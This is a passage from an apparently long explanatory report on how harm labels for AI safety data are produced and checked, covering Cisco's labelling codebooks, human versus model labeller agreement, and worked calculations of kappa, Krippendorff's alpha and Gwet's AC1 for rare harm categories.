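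For hate speech, the range was only 3 to 20 per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda attribute this to the concept being easy to state, but HarmBench also has no hate speech category, so there was less to disagree about.

The second experiment compared people with models. Four human labellers and several models read the full documents and labelled the same 392 conversations, and the researchers counted how often three people, or three models from different companies, did not all agree. The third experiment used WildChat, a public collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. Six models labelled 1,200 of these for each category, once with Cisco's paragraph and once with the full document, and the researchers weighted the results to match ordinary traffic, where harm is rare. The table gives results for the intent label. Its last two columns compare GPT-5.4 Mini with Anthropic's Claude Opus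 4.6, the pair used for the study's headline figure.

| Per 1,000 conversations | Three people not unanimous (HarmBench) | Three models not unanimous (HarmBench) | Two models disagree, paragraph (WildChat) | Two models disagree, full document (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

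Long documents reduced disagreement for every model in every category, on both labels. That consistency is harder to dismiss than the largest reduction, in which disagreement between two models on harassment fell by a factor of 57, from 22.9 to 0.4. Other reductions were much smaller, such as a factor of about 2.6 for the same two models on non-violent crime.

### Why the models agreed

Berlin and Swanda conclude that models follow a written specification more faithfully than people do. But the gap is large only for non-violent crime, where three people disagreed on about 118 of the 392 conversations and the models disagreed on 33. That gap may come mostly from the rule on piracy. One published example of human disagreement is a request to download a copyrighted film for free, listed with a note of 100 similar cases. Only one labeller in four marked it as a crime, although the specification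 covers piracy. If most of those cases are among the 118, people may have been at least as consistent as the models on the other conversations.

Berlin and Swanda blame the intuition that piracy "isn't really crime". But they also mention that the codebook treats "How do people pirate software?" as a request for information. A labeller who remembered that ruling could reasonably have left the film request unmarked, so the codebook seems at least partly at fault.

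Models might also agree because they learned similar habits in training, whatever the document contains. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) raised this worry for political science, where a model may label "protest" by its general idea of a protest instead of the researcher's definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping definitions between labels, so that the definition of one kind of protest appeared under the name of another. On news reports of American protests, a small model followed the swapped definition 10.75% of the time and the original meaning 55.8% of the time. The test is artificial, since a sensible reader might suspect a misprint, and larger models may be better at following odd instructions. But it still shows that a model can get the right answer without using the definition.

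Shared habits could explain part of the gap between people and models in Cisco's results. But the same models labelled the same WildChat conversations both times, so shared habits can't easily explain why disagreement fell there, and the document must have had some effect.

Disagreement may have fallen partly because the models flagged fewer conversations. The harassment document tells labellers to flag a conversation only when every required element is "unambiguously present", and in the smallest case the sample had just 16 positives. If two models label almost everything harmless, they will agree almost all the time. Berlin and Swanda don't correct for chance agreement, so their figures don't show how much of the change came from clearer rules and how much from rarer labels.

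Labellers can read even a long codebook differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and asked them whether responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The researchers had written the scenarios to bring principles into conflict, so agreement would have been higher on ordinary cases. But many of the disagreements came from different readings of the Model Spec's principles. Cisco's documents, which are also long, probably produced more agreement because they contain rulings on specific cases.

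There are other reasons for caution. Cisco sells systems that depend on these labels. It hasn't released the documents, on the grounds that they describe harmful behaviour in detail, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Each model labelled each conversation only once, and the researchers didn't test which parts of the documents mattered.

### Agreement on the wrong rule

Cisco's harassment document shows how a precise rule can be wrong. Version 1.0 excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it missed 65% of the harassment that human labellers had found. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, and all four labellers had marked 23 of the 26 as harassment. Models could have applied version 1.0 in perfect agreement and left those cases out anyway. Version 1.5 still missed 48% of the harassment.

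Cisco's team took the labellers' verdict in this case as evidence of a problem with the document, but treated their verdict on film piracy as a failure to follow it. Either interpretation could be correct. Somebody has to decide what the category is for, because that can't be determined from agreement between models.

Rewriting a rule to increase agreement can also change what it requires. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether real chatbot responses complied with each of 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic had published for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. The researchers then used a model to reword some of the most disputed rules. One had required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version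 only required them not to "promote or condone" these things, and disagreement between twelve simulated readers fell by about 90%.

Most people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a recipe for pasta sauce clearly obeys the new rule, and it's unclear whether it obeys the old one. The new rule is easier to apply because it requires less. The rule's author may have wanted that, but the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee it.

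### What people can hold in their heads

Berlin and Swanda argue that documents like theirs contain more than a person can keep in mind while labelling, so people fall back on rules of thumb. They cite psychological research for this rather than measuring it themselves. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people given detailed guidelines applied them quite consistently. But those labellers had one yes/no question to answer about each of 200 short posts, while Cisco's had to apply several long documents to every conversation. Facebook's moderators reportedly worked from 300 pages of guidelines.

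Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most people disagreed with most models. They found that labellers often chose one category per conversation when they should have considered each category separately. Better task design could prevent much of this. In *Taming our wild data*, Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues (2024) recommend dividing a difficult judgment into smaller steps. For harm labels, that could mean showing one category at a time, asking about the target before asking about hostility, and keeping the boundary rulings in a searchable list. Labellers also need training and enough time per item to look things up.

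A model can read the whole document every time without applying all of it. In Cisco's tests, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.4 models, flagged too much in 93% of its disagreements with Opus. It reacted to harmful keywords but didn't apply the exclusions that followed them. A longer list of exclusions could make this worse.

### Pilot rounds

Nobody can foresee every awkward case, so a codebook needs trial runs. Lacy and colleagues advise labellers to practise on material that resembles the study material but isn't part of it, until their labels are reliable. Practising on the real items would make their later labels less independent. For the same reason, if reliability is too low once the real work has begun, Lacy and colleagues recommend having new labellers redo it.

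A team labelling harm could practise on conversations from the same source that it will keep out of the training data and the reference labels. Nakamura and colleagues suggest starting by hand with a small random sample. Because harm is rare, the team should add some suspected cases, or it may finish the pilot without seeing any harassment.

During the pilot, labellers should discuss their disagreements freely, as long as they record every decision in the codebook. People who weren't in those discussions should then test the codebook by labelling new items without conferring. Van Enschot and colleagues note that several rounds are often necessary.

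Models can speed up the rounds of revision by finding the hard cases. In the tutoring study by He and colleagues, six models applied an early codebook to 6,595 remarks, and experts labelled some of the remarks the models disagreed on, giving reasons. A model then used those reasons to rewrite the codebook. Models using the new version matched the experts' reference labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a version that experts had refined over six months of weekly meetings. The experts' reasons were essential, because disagreement between models can locate a boundary but can't show which side of it the experts would choose. Two fully automatic methods produced codebooks that did worse than the one the project started with.

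### When the rules change after labelling

Pilots won't catch every problem, and Cisco's harassment document has already gone through several versions. Each version changes what the label means. If a developer collects 50,000 labels under a rule that permits invented accusations against politicians and another 50,000 under a rule that forbids them, a reward model trained on the combined dataset will learn some mixture of the two rules.

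To prevent this, the team needs to record which version of the codebook each label was made with, and to write a dated note of what changed and why whenever it revises the codebook. It can then find the older items that the new rule affects and relabel them. It should also rerun a fixed set of test conversations after each change, as Cisco does, because a ruling that settles one case can lead to wrong labels in another.

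When a codebook's definitions change, its worked examples have to change too. When Mishra, Gupta and colleagues swapped definitions but left the examples in the prompt with their old labels, models tended to follow the examples. Relabelling the examples to match made models much more likely to apply the new definitions.

In the same study, fine-tuning two small models on the original labels increased their tendency to apply the original meanings by 5 to 29 percentage points across all three datasets. A safety classifier trained under version 1.0 may therefore keep applying version 1.0 after its developer gives it the text of version 1.5, and would need retraining on new labels. When models do the labelling, even a cosmetic edit should count as a new version. In He and colleagues' study of political events, reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the labels, even though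 the definitions stayed the same.

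## Measuring agreement between labellers

Once a codebook has passed its pilot rounds, the team can test how reliable its labels are by having two or more labellers apply it to the same items and calculating how much they agree. Most misleading results come from the choice of labellers and items rather than from the calculation, which takes minutes.

### What makes an agreement test valid

Hayes and Krippendorff set out the basic conditions for testing agreement. Labellers must follow the same instructions and work independently. The items should be a random sample, or close to one, of the material that the labels will cover. Another team should also be able to find similar labellers, because the test should predict what other people would do with the same codebook. A model used as a labeller doesn't meet this last condition if its developer has since withdrawn it.

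Teams often break the independence condition through what looks like good practice. For example, they may let labellers consult each other when the codebook doesn't cover a case, which makes the labels unusable for measuring reproducibility (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*). Deadlines can also inflate agreement, because rushed labellers fall back on shortcuts (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*).

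Disagreements between labellers need settling before anyone uses the labels, but the agreement figure has to come from the original labels. Lacy and colleagues recommend choosing one of the competing labels at random, because a discussion or a ruling by the codebook's author would add an unknown amount of personal bias.

Lacy and colleagues also warn against testing a fixed percentage of the material. Seven per cent of 500 items is 35, which may be too few, while 7% of 10,000 is 700, which is usually more than enough. For harm labels, even 700 may not be enough. Krippendorff's rule, as Artstein and Poesio report it, is that every category in the codebook should appear in the sample often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two labellers each mark 5% of responses harmful, they would both mark the same response harmful by chance 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so five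 chance agreements would take 2,000 responses. If each marks 1%, five would take 50,000.

If labelling goes on for more than two months, Lacy and colleagues advise testing agreement between labellers a second time and checking whether labellers agree with their own earlier work.

### Three experts and a kappa of 0.74

Published figures don't always show whether a test met these conditions. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety classifier that reads a question with its image, a model's reasoning and the final answer. To label the training data, three models voted on whether each exchange was safe, potentially harmful or harmful. Three human experts then labelled the exchanges on which all three models chose different labels. Xiang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 between the experts and say it confirms that the human labelling is reliable.

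The experts independently labelled 50 practice exchanges and discussed them until they agreed on every ambiguous case. Agreement was then measured on a subset of the exchanges on which the models had disagreed. Discussing practice exchanges is a normal part of a pilot, but the paper doesn't state how big the subset was, whether it overlapped with the 50 practice exchanges, or whether the experts labelled it without conferring.

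If they did work separately, the 0.74 shows that three people who had trained together agreed fairly well on exchanges that were hard for models. People who hadn't trained together might agree less, because the published criteria have only about a sentence for each level, and some of what the experts settled in discussion may never have been written down. The figure is also a poor guide to agreement on ordinary exchanges. In the training set, 161 of the 287 exchanges that split the models were labelled "harmful" (56%). Harm is much rarer in ordinary traffic, where the same experts could get a far lower kappa without labelling any worse.

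### Five ways to calculate agreement

Suppose labellers A and B judge the same 1,000 responses.

| | B says harmful | B says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says harmful** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **A says safe** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

**Percent agreement** is the share of items with matching labels, here (20 + 920) / 1,000 = 94%. A and B could have agreed nearly as often without reading the responses. Each marks 5% of responses harmful. If they chose that 5% at random, both would say "harmful" on 0.25% of responses (0.05 × 0.05) and both would say "safe" on 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree on 90.5%.

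Chance-corrected coefficients take this into account. Three of the best-known ones share a formula, in which Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The numerator is the agreement that A and B achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. The three coefficients differ only in how they estimate Ae.

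**Scott's pi** pools everyone's labels. If p is the share of all labels that say "harmful", here 0.05, then

Ae = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905

pi = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 = 0.37

**Cohen's kappa** uses each labeller's own rate instead of the pooled one. A and B both mark 5% harmful, so kappa is also 0.37. If all 60 disagreements went the same way, with A marking 80 responses harmful and B marking only 20 of those, pi would stay the same but kappa would rise slightly, to 0.38. Artstein and Poesio find that the difference between pi and kappa is usually small and shrinks as the number of labellers grows. Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, is a version of Scott's pi that counts matching pairs of labels.

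**Krippendorff's alpha** uses disagreement instead of agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. A and B disagree on 60 of the 1,000 responses, so Do is 0.06. To find De, imagine putting all 2,000 labels in a hat, 100 marked "harmful" and 1,900 marked "safe", and drawing two of them. The chance that they differ is

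De = 2 × (100 / 2,000) × (1,900 / 1,999) = 0.095

alpha = 1 − 0.06 / 0.095 = 0.37

A and B disagreed 37% less often than they would have by chance. With two labellers and yes/no labels, alpha is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size. James wrongly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this case, though the two values are often close.

**Gwet's AC1** starts from a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that a labeller is either certain about an item, and right, or guesses by tossing a coin. Agreement is due to chance only if at least one labeller guessed, and in that case they agree half the time. Nobody can observe the guessing, so Gwet estimates how common it is from how evenly the labels divide, using 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when half the labels say "harmful" and close to 0 when hardly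 any do. Half of it is the chance agreement:

Ae = 2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.845 / 0.905 = 0.93

The same labels therefore score 0.37 or 0.93, depending on the coefficient. The gap is this large only because "harmful" is rare. Suppose A and B had both said "harmful" on 470 responses, both said "safe" on 470, and disagreed on 60 as before. Agreement would still be 94%, but expected agreement would be 0.5 under either definition of chance, and every coefficient would be 0.88.

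### Hayes and Krippendorff's case for alpha

Alpha is the most common coefficient in communication research and kappa in most other fields, according to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024). Hayes and Krippendorff proposed alpha as the standard after comparing the alternatives against five requirements.

A coefficient of agreement should not depend on how many labellers there are or which of them labelled which item. It should reflect only the categories that labellers used, because otherwise a team could change the score by adding unused ones. Its scale should have a clear meaning, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when labels have no relation to the items. It should suit the type of data, including ordered scales, and there should be a way to calculate its uncertainty.

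Percent agreement fails most of these. It tends to fall as the number of categories grows, and 0% would mean that labellers disagreed about every item, which rarely happens if they work independently. Hayes and Krippendorff object that Cohen's kappa treats each labeller's habits as part of chance. If A has a lower threshold for harm than B, that difference is a sign of unreliability, but kappa partly discounts it, as in the example where kappa rose to 0.38.

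Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing, which is useful when hundreds of crowdworkers each label a small part of a dataset. In Hayes and Krippendorff's election study, the observers made only 159 of the 200 possible judgments, but alpha could still be calculated using every article.

### The dispute over rare categories

The strongest complaint about alpha, pi and kappa is that they can be very low when labellers almost always agree. In an example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both rate 118 people positive, and they disagree on the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, but pi is −0.03, which is worse than chance and which Gwet considers counterintuitive. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

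In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested measures of agreement by having more than 300 people compare the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were right and could estimate how much agreement was luck. They assembled the judgments into 384 sessions, each with 100 items judged by two people, and varied the difficulty, the number of categories and how unevenly the right answers were divided. True reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 averaged 0.60 and alpha averaged 0.24. When the right answers were split 99 to 1, true reliability was still 0.56, but alpha averaged less than 0.05. Percent agreement overstated reliability by 13 points on average, but it best predicted which sessions were more reliable.

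Zhao and colleagues think alpha, pi and kappa measure agreement incorrectly because their formulas are based on labellers guessing as much as possible, when real labellers guess reluctantly and only on hard items.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. When one category is very common, labellers can agree often and be right often without telling the categories apart, so the real test is whether they agree on the rare one. They show that in such cases pi and kappa are close to the proportion of items put in the rare category by one labeller that the other also put there. A marked 50 responses harmful, and B agreed on 20 of them, or 40%, which is close to the alpha of 0.37. By a stricter count, both labellers marked only 20 of the 80 responses that at least one of them marked harmful. In Gwet's example, the raters never agreed on a negative case.

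Careless labelling shows how much this matters. The table compares A and B with two other pairs judging 1,000 responses.

| Labellers | Percent agreement | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Two people who each mark a random 5% harmful | 90.5% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| A and someone who marks everything safe | 95% | −0.03 | 0.95 |

Replacing labeller B with someone who never marks anything harmful raises both percent agreement and AC1. Two people who don't read the responses can expect an AC1 of 0.90. These results illustrate Krippendorff's objection, reported by Lacy and colleagues, that AC1 has its zero in the wrong place. Alpha is zero when labels are unrelated to items, whereas AC1 is zero when every combination of labels is equally common.

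AC1's model of guessing also fits harm labels badly. It assumes that labellers who are certain are right and that those who are unsure pick a label at random. But people can be confident and still disagree about harm, and an unsure labeller may well default to "safe".

A calculation from Gwet's formulas shows that the critics have a point. Suppose two labellers each judge 97% of harmful responses and 97% of safe ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Only the proportion of responses that are harmful changes.

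| Share of responses that are harmful | Percent agreement | Alpha | AC1 | Share of each labeller's "harmful" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.2% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 97% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 0.59 | 0.93 | 63% |
| 1% | 94.2% | 0.23 | 0.94 | 25% |

The labellers are equally skilled in every row, so alpha doesn't measure skill, and comparing alphas from datasets with different prevalence can be unfair to the labellers. But the labels do get worse as harmful responses become rarer. When only 1% of responses are harmful, false alarms on the other 99% outnumber the real cases, and three in four "harmful" labels are wrong. Zhao and colleagues' measure of true reliability doesn't reflect this, because it gives every item equal weight, and when 99% of them are harmless it depends almost entirely on those.

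Alpha gives a developer the more useful warning, because the developer trains on the labels, not on the labellers' skill. Lacy and colleagues advise reporting AC1 instead of alpha when agreement is high and alpha is low. They worry that researchers will struggle to publish studies of things that are truly rare, such as elderly people on television. For harm labels, following this advice would hide the problem that matters most. Reporting AC1 alongside alpha is fine, provided that readers don't judge the two by the same standards. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the usual verbal grades for kappa don't apply to AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's expected agreement can't exceed 0.5, so any two labellers with 94% agreement will have an AC1 of at least 0.88, regardless of which labels they agreed on.

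### Samples with enough harm in them

Krippendorff recommends stratified sampling for rare categories, which means dividing the material into groups and taking more items from the groups likely to contain the rare category. For harmfulness, a team could first run a rough classifier and oversample the responses it flags. The labellers shouldn't know which responses were flagged.

The team then has to correct for the oversampling when it calculates alpha. Suppose the classifier flags 5,000 of 100,000 responses, and two labellers judge 500 flagged responses and 500 unflagged ones. Among the flagged responses, both labellers say "harmful" on 200, both say "safe" on 200, and they disagree on 100. Among the unflagged ones, both say "safe" on 495 and they disagree on 5. Treating all 1,000 as a single sample gives an alpha of 0.72. But each flagged response in the sample represents 10 in the full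 set, and each unflagged one represents 190. Weighting the responses accordingly gives an alpha of 0.66.

The weighted figure is also sensitive to a few disagreements. If the labellers had disagreed on 10 unflagged responses instead of 5, it would have been 0.56. A team that oversamples should therefore still label plenty of unflagged responses, and report the agreement for each group as well as the weighted total.

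An unweighted balanced sample is fine for finding faults in a codebook, but it can't show how reliable the labels will be on real traffic. In the example of the 97% accurate labellers, a developer who tested on balanced data would report an alpha of 0.88, and might then collect labels from traffic where alpha was 0.23.

### Severity scales

On a severity scale, a split between "safe" and "severe" is a worse disagreement than one between "minor" and "moderate". Pi and ordinary kappa count both the same, but alpha can weight each disagreement by the squared distance between the labels. On a four-level scale with equal steps, a split between the two ends then counts nine times as much as a split between neighbouring levels. If the steps may not be equal, the ordinal version of alpha bases the distance on how many of the assigned labels fall between the two levels.

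Agreement scores can depend heavily on whether the measure accounts for the order of the ratings. In the election study, which used a four-point scale, ordinal alpha was 0.76. Treating the four ratings as unordered categories gave 0.48 for the same data, because most disagreements were only one step apart. Xiang and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which also ignores order, so their score of 0.74 might have been higher with an ordinal measure.

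But ordinal alpha can be high even when labellers often disagree about which items belong in the top level. Calculated from Hayes and Krippendorff's published table, alpha is 0.76 for the whole scale but only 0.43 for whether an article got the highest rating, and 0.69 for whether it got the lowest. If those ratings had been harm severities, a developer could have reported 0.76 and then trained on "severe" labels that two people often wouldn't both have given. Any cut-off that determines how training treats a response needs its own yes/no alpha as well.

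### How uncertain the figure is

A different sample of items would give a different alpha, so a single number looks more precise than it is. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend estimating the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A computer draws pairs of judgments at random from the original data, putting each pair back after drawing it, until it has as many pairs as the original. It calculates alpha, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

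In their example, alpha was 0.76 and the interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. The same 10,000 results can be used to estimate the probability that the true value is below a chosen minimum. That probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for a minimum of 0.80, a common standard in content analysis.

Labelling more items doesn't make alpha much more precise if few of them are harmful. A and B labelled 1,000 responses, but an approximate 95% interval around their alpha of 0.37 still runs from 0.24 to 0.49. With the same 94% agreement and equal numbers of harmful and safe responses, it would run only from about 0.85 to 0.91. The first interval is wide mostly because there were only 20 responses that both marked harmful.

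Some papers instead report that agreement was significantly better than chance, which is a very easy test to pass. A and B would pass it, because their interval is well above zero, even though they agreed on only a quarter of the responses that either of them called harmful. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers should compare agreement with perfect agreement, and decide how far short it can fall before the data is unsuitable for its later use.

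These intervals usually leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of labellers. The established formulas account only for the choice of items, as Gwet (2008) notes in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*. If A and B happen to share an unusual view of harm, a narrow interval shows only that the two of them would agree about as often on other responses, and the only real remedy is to test more labellers.

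### Separate figures for each harm category

Alpha measures agreement on one label at a time, and Lacy and colleagues call for a separate test of every variable in a study. A codebook with many kinds of harm therefore needs a separate alpha for each yes/no label, such as harassment or fraud. An average across categories could look acceptable because labellers agree about sexual content, which is common in the sample, even though they hardly agree about dangerous medical advice.

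How a team groups its categories can also change the measured agreement. *Inter-Coder Agreement*, from an online textbook, gives an example with two coders, 86 cases and three categories, in which most cases belong to category 0. Alpha is 0.686 for all three categories. Merging the two rare ones raises it to 0.789, because the coders no longer have to tell them apart. Dropping category 0 leaves four cases. The coders agree on three of them, but alpha falls to 0.000 because one coder never used category 1.

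An alpha based on four cases is nearly meaningless, so each category's alpha should be reported with its counts. From the four counts for a category (both yes, both no, and the two kinds of disagreement), readers can calculate every coefficient described here and see whether one labeller marks that harm far more often than the other. If a category has only a few positives, the team should find more examples before drawing any conclusion about its reliability. Merging it into a larger category would give a more stable figure, but that figure would apply to the broader label, which the developer may not want to train on.

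## How much labellers disagree, and why

Published agreement figures for harm labels range from slightly better than a coin toss to nearly perfect, partly because labellers judged such different things. In the *BeaverTails* dataset (2023), crowdworkers judged answers to risky questions. For *WildGuard* (2024), three people labelled each item in a test set of 1,725 prompts and responses. For *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), experts marked the harmful steps in tasks that AI agents carry out with software tools. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examined whether compressing a model's working memory makes it refuse less often, and its labellers sorted 200 responses into refusals and compliance. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used no human labellers and instead compared three safety classifiers on responses from models that consult documents before answering.

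| Source and year | Question | Labellers | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BeaverTails*, 2023 | Is this exchange safe? | Crowdworkers | Percent agreement | 81.68% |
| *BeaverTails*, 2023 | Which response is less harmful? | Crowdworkers | Percent agreement | 60.91% |
| *WildGuard*, 2024 | Is the prompt harmful? | Three people per item | Fleiss' kappa | 0.55 |
| *WildGuard*, 2024 | Is the response harmful? | Three people per item | Fleiss' kappa | 0.50 |
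| *WildGuard*, 2024 | Did the model refuse? | Three people per item | Fleiss' kappa | 0.72 |
| Xiang and colleagues, 2025 | How harmful is this exchange? | Three experts | Fleiss' kappa | 0.74 |
| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, 2025 | Is this step harmful? | Experts | Fleiss' kappa | 0.82 |
| *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, 2026 | Did the model refuse or comply? | People who couldn't see which model wrote the response | Cohen's kappa | 0.89 |
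| *RAG-Safety-Bench*, 2026 | Is the response safe? | Three classifiers, compared in pairs | Cohen's kappa | 0.47 to 0.66 |

The table isn't a ranking. The two percentages aren't corrected for chance. About 55% of the exchanges in the larger release of BeaverTails are unsafe, so two people guessing in that proportion would agree about 51% of the time. Correcting for this turns 81.68% into roughly 0.63, and the 60.91% for comparisons into roughly 0.22. (Both conversions assume that the published rates are averages over pairs of labellers.)

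The choice of items matters as much as the choice of coefficient. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) had five models sort prompts about malicious software and calculated kappa on the 6,552 prompts that all five judged. That left out 123 prompts, at least some because a provider's content filter had blocked them, and those may have been among the most dangerous. The WildGuard team built a second test set and kept only the items on which its labellers agreed, so a classifier can do very well on that set without being tested on hard cases.

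Agreement rates are safer to compare within one study. WildGuard's labellers agreed more about whether a model had refused than about whether the same response was harmful. The KV cache study narrowed the refusal question further by counting any usable harmful help as compliance, even if a warning comes first. People agree more easily on narrow questions like this, but a refusal label can't replace a harm label.

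Labellers can also mark similar shares of items as harmful while disagreeing about which ones. The three classifiers in RAG-Safety-Bench marked 14%, 17% and 20% of responses as harmful, but their agreement on individual responses, measured by kappa, was only moderate. Each classifier was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm.

Older datasets provide less information about disagreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how Anthropic, when it collected HH-RLHF in 2022, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement. The company hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking.

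### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree better than crowdworkers when rating chatbot responses to people in distress. The team wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four chatbots answered 90 prompts each. After training together for 90 minutes, three certified psychiatrists independently rated all 360 responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which chatbot had written them.

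The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical ratings:

ICC = variation between responses / (variation between responses + variation between raters + leftover variation)

An ICC of 1 means all the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between responses, and 0 means none of it does. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.40 is poor. All eight factors fell below that, ranging from 0.087 to 0.295. The table lists five of them, with each psychiatrist's average rating.

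| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The low figures for harm are partly due to how little the responses varied in harmfulness. Average ratings for severity and likelihood were close to 4 or above, so the psychiatrists saw little danger in most responses. The ICC falls when responses hardly differ, much as alpha does when harm is rare. The psychiatrists also barely distinguished the two harm factors, which had a correlation of 0.914. Raters seem to find such scales difficult in general. In *Farsight* (2024), seven people rated harms that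 AI applications might cause, and the average weighted kappa between raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although average disagreement was slightly higher for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. On a five-point scale, ratings of those responses were on average 0.602 points from the mean of the three raters, compared with 0.598 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD. These differences are modest, but the six most disputed responses in the study all concerned suicide or self-harm, where a developer would least want to be unsure.

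The raters disagreed most about boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C said that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The negative alpha comes from this consistent gap between the raters' scores, not from ranking the responses in opposite orders, since the ICC for the same factor was slightly positive.

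Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, and both standards are defensible in psychiatric practice. But the rubric also contributed to the disagreement. A score of 2 means the response has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 means it clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when needed. A response that refers the user to a doctor but doesn't say it comes from an AI fits neither description. If the rubric had asked separately whether the response identifies itself as an AI and whether it recommends professional help, A and C would probably have agreed far more often. They would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot must identify itself, but the developer could have settled that openly in the codebook.

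In the rubric that Jafari and colleagues published, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm". Yet they interpret Rater C's high scores for severity and likelihood as a sign that C saw the most harm, and describe this as part of a coherent, demanding outlook. Unless C used the scale backwards, C was the psychiatrist strictest about boundaries but least worried about harm. If C did use it backwards, some of the disagreement was a mistake that nobody caught in the training session.

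The interviews still support the idea that the psychiatrists had different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold response would make a person close the chat and never seek help. Longer training might have brought their ratings together, but Jafari and colleagues fear that the agreement would have reflected conformity. They also stress that three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the profession. The study shows that experts can disagree about harm, but a different panel or a better rubric might produce more agreement.

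### Disagreeing with oneself

Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how often they would have contradicted themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in two public datasets with ratings on 100-point scales.

In PRISM, people rate chatbots' answers. In 44 cases, one person rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's offer of help in reply to "Hello". Another gave 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether burying a geocache (a hidden container in an outdoor treasure hunt) is allowed.

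Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers people give when they have no opinion. They think 14 more were opinions formed on the spot. One person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the next. These cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They also concern the quality of answers rather than their harmfulness, and a person with no real opinion about the quality of a greeting may have a firm one about whether an answer on bomb-making is harmful.

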